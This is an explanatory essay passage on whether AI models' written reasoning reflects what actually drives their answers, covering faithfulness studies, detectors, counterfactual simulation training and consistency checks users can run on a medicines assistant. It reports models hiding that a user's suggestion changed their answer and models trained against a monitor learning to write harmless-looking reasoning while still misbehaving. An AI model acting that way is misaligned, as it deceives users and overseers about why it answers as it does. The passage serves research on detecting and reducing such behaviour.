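A more hopeful argument is that on hard problems a model can't reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the text is part of the computation and should be more informative. The altered-step results support this, at least for small models. But Barez and colleagues point out that some models do better on certain tasks when they write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. An improvement from writing more therefore doesn't show that the words matter. Altering a step is a better test because it changes what the text says without removing it.

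But reasoning that a model relies on can still be bad or incomplete. Shen and colleagues had annotators label explanations based on visible flaws, and the annotators judged 18% unfaithful on easy logic questions and 38% on hard ones. For biology questions, they judged 20% unfaithful on familiar material and 74% on unfamiliar.

Difficulty here means difficulty for the particular model. The medicines assistant gets 99.1% of questions about common drugs right, so its answers may hardly depend on the reasons it writes. For rare drugs, where it gets 68% right, its written steps probably influence the answer more. If so, the user can learn more from those steps about how the assistant reached its answer when the question is about a rare drug, where the answer is also less reliable.

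### Detecting one unfaithful explanation

Shen and colleagues also tested 11 methods for deciding whether a particular explanation is unfaithful. They scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged explanations that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful explanations that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best method overall was an AI judge that read the whole explanation. Its F1 was 0.65 to 0.79 on explanations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but only 0.42 to 0.71 on those from the stronger GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flagging every explanation as unfaithful would already score 0.49 across all four models, because about 33% of the explanations had that label. The share was lower for the two stronger models, so flagging all of their explanations would score less than 0.49.

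Methods that altered the reasoning did best in mathematics, where each step tends to depend on the one before. Adding a mistake gave an F1 score of 0.67 for Llama on algebra problems, but only 0.15 for GPT-4o mini on biology questions.

The labels came from flaws that people could see in the text, so the comparison favours judges that read the text. It would penalise a method for correctly flagging a well-argued explanation that hid the answer's real cause. Nobody has a direct record of what caused each answer, so the true detection rate is unknown.

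Even if the labels are correct, such a detector would help the user only a little. Suppose 20 of 100 explanations are unfaithful, and the detector flags 12 of them along with 12 faithful ones, for an F1 of 0.55. Of the 76 it doesn't flag, 68 are faithful, so an unflagged explanation has an 89% chance of being faithful, compared with 80% without the detector.

### Training models to explain themselves

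Developers can also try to train models to give more faithful explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its reasoning helps a second model predict what the first would do in a slightly different case.

1. They write two versions of a question, for example with and without the user's opinion.
2. The model answers both. The second model, called the simulator, sees the reasoning for one version and predicts the answer to the other.
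3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning, for instance to admit that the user's opinion changed its answer, until the simulator gets it right.
4. They train the model towards reasoning that leads to correct predictions and away from reasoning that doesn't.

On logic problems with planted hints, the share of influenced answers that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to hints that the model hadn't seen in training. In one case, a user who had eaten their husband's last doughnut suggested that this was fine. Before training, the model agreed without acknowledging the suggestion's influence. After training, it still gave in, but readers could see why, because it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer "no" to match the user's view.

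The gains were much smaller for more general changes, such as asking about a different object or reversing a question. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two percentage points at best, and on some datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations. Training also did little for hints against an option. A 0-to-100 score combining detections and false alarms rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for those against one. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on planted hints and training on general changes. The explanations from a model trained this way may disclose that it followed a professor and still misrepresent how it weighed the facts about two drugs.

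The details of the reward matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the models learned to write such reasoning while still misbehaving.

### An average rate and this explanation

If the company published a faithfulness score, it would have the same limits as the 96%. In Young's study, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of the hints that changed its answers, but only 16.7% of those that referred to its own earlier answer. The first figure would badly mislead a user who wrote "You told me last week that these were safe." Even the second is an average over many questions, so it would not show whether the explanation on the screen left anything out.

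These rates also cover only the cases in which a hint changed the answer, and a user doesn't know whether that has happened. If a leading question changes the assistant's answer 30% of the time, and the assistant doesn't mention the question's influence in 30% of those cases, then 9% of its explanations after a leading question omit something that changed the answer. The user may not be able to tell from the text which explanations these are.

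### Checks a user can run

A user can't look inside the assistant but can change the question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that many failures can be seen only by comparing a model's answers to related questions. Some changes to the question should not affect the answer, and others should change it in a predictable way. As with rewording, each check below needs new sessions and several attempts at each version of the question.

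1. **Remove the suggestion.** Replace "These are fine together, aren't they?" with "Can I take these together?" and take out any mention of what a doctor, a friend or the assistant said before. Look for suggestions in pasted text and connected accounts too. If the assistant answered "safe" five times out of five with the suggestion and once out of five without it, luck is an unlikely explanation. A split that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time if the suggestion made no difference.
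2. **Ask the reversed question.** "Is it dangerous to take these together?" should get a "no" if the first answer was "safe". If the assistant says "yes" and now brings up bleeding, its reasons are following the wording of the question.
3. **Change the fact that supposedly decided the answer.** Ask the assistant which fact would change its mind, then change that fact and nothing else. If it relied on the different enzymes, ask it to suppose that one enzyme breaks down both drugs.

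The third check needs the most care. If the answer stays "safe", the enzymes may have played no part, or the other two reasons may have been enough without them. Changing all three facts together helps to distinguish these two explanations. If the answer changes, the assistant can use the fact when someone points it out, but this doesn't prove that it used the fact the first time.

Passing all three checks doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful either. An assistant that had memorised "safe" for this pair would pass the first two whatever reasons it gave. Failing one is more informative because it reveals a change that the stated reasons didn't predict. For these two drugs, the most useful test may be to add a fact that the assistant left out. If it still answers "safe" after the user adds that both drugs thin the blood, and gives no reason why the bleeding risk is acceptable, the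 user should stop testing it and call a pharmacist.
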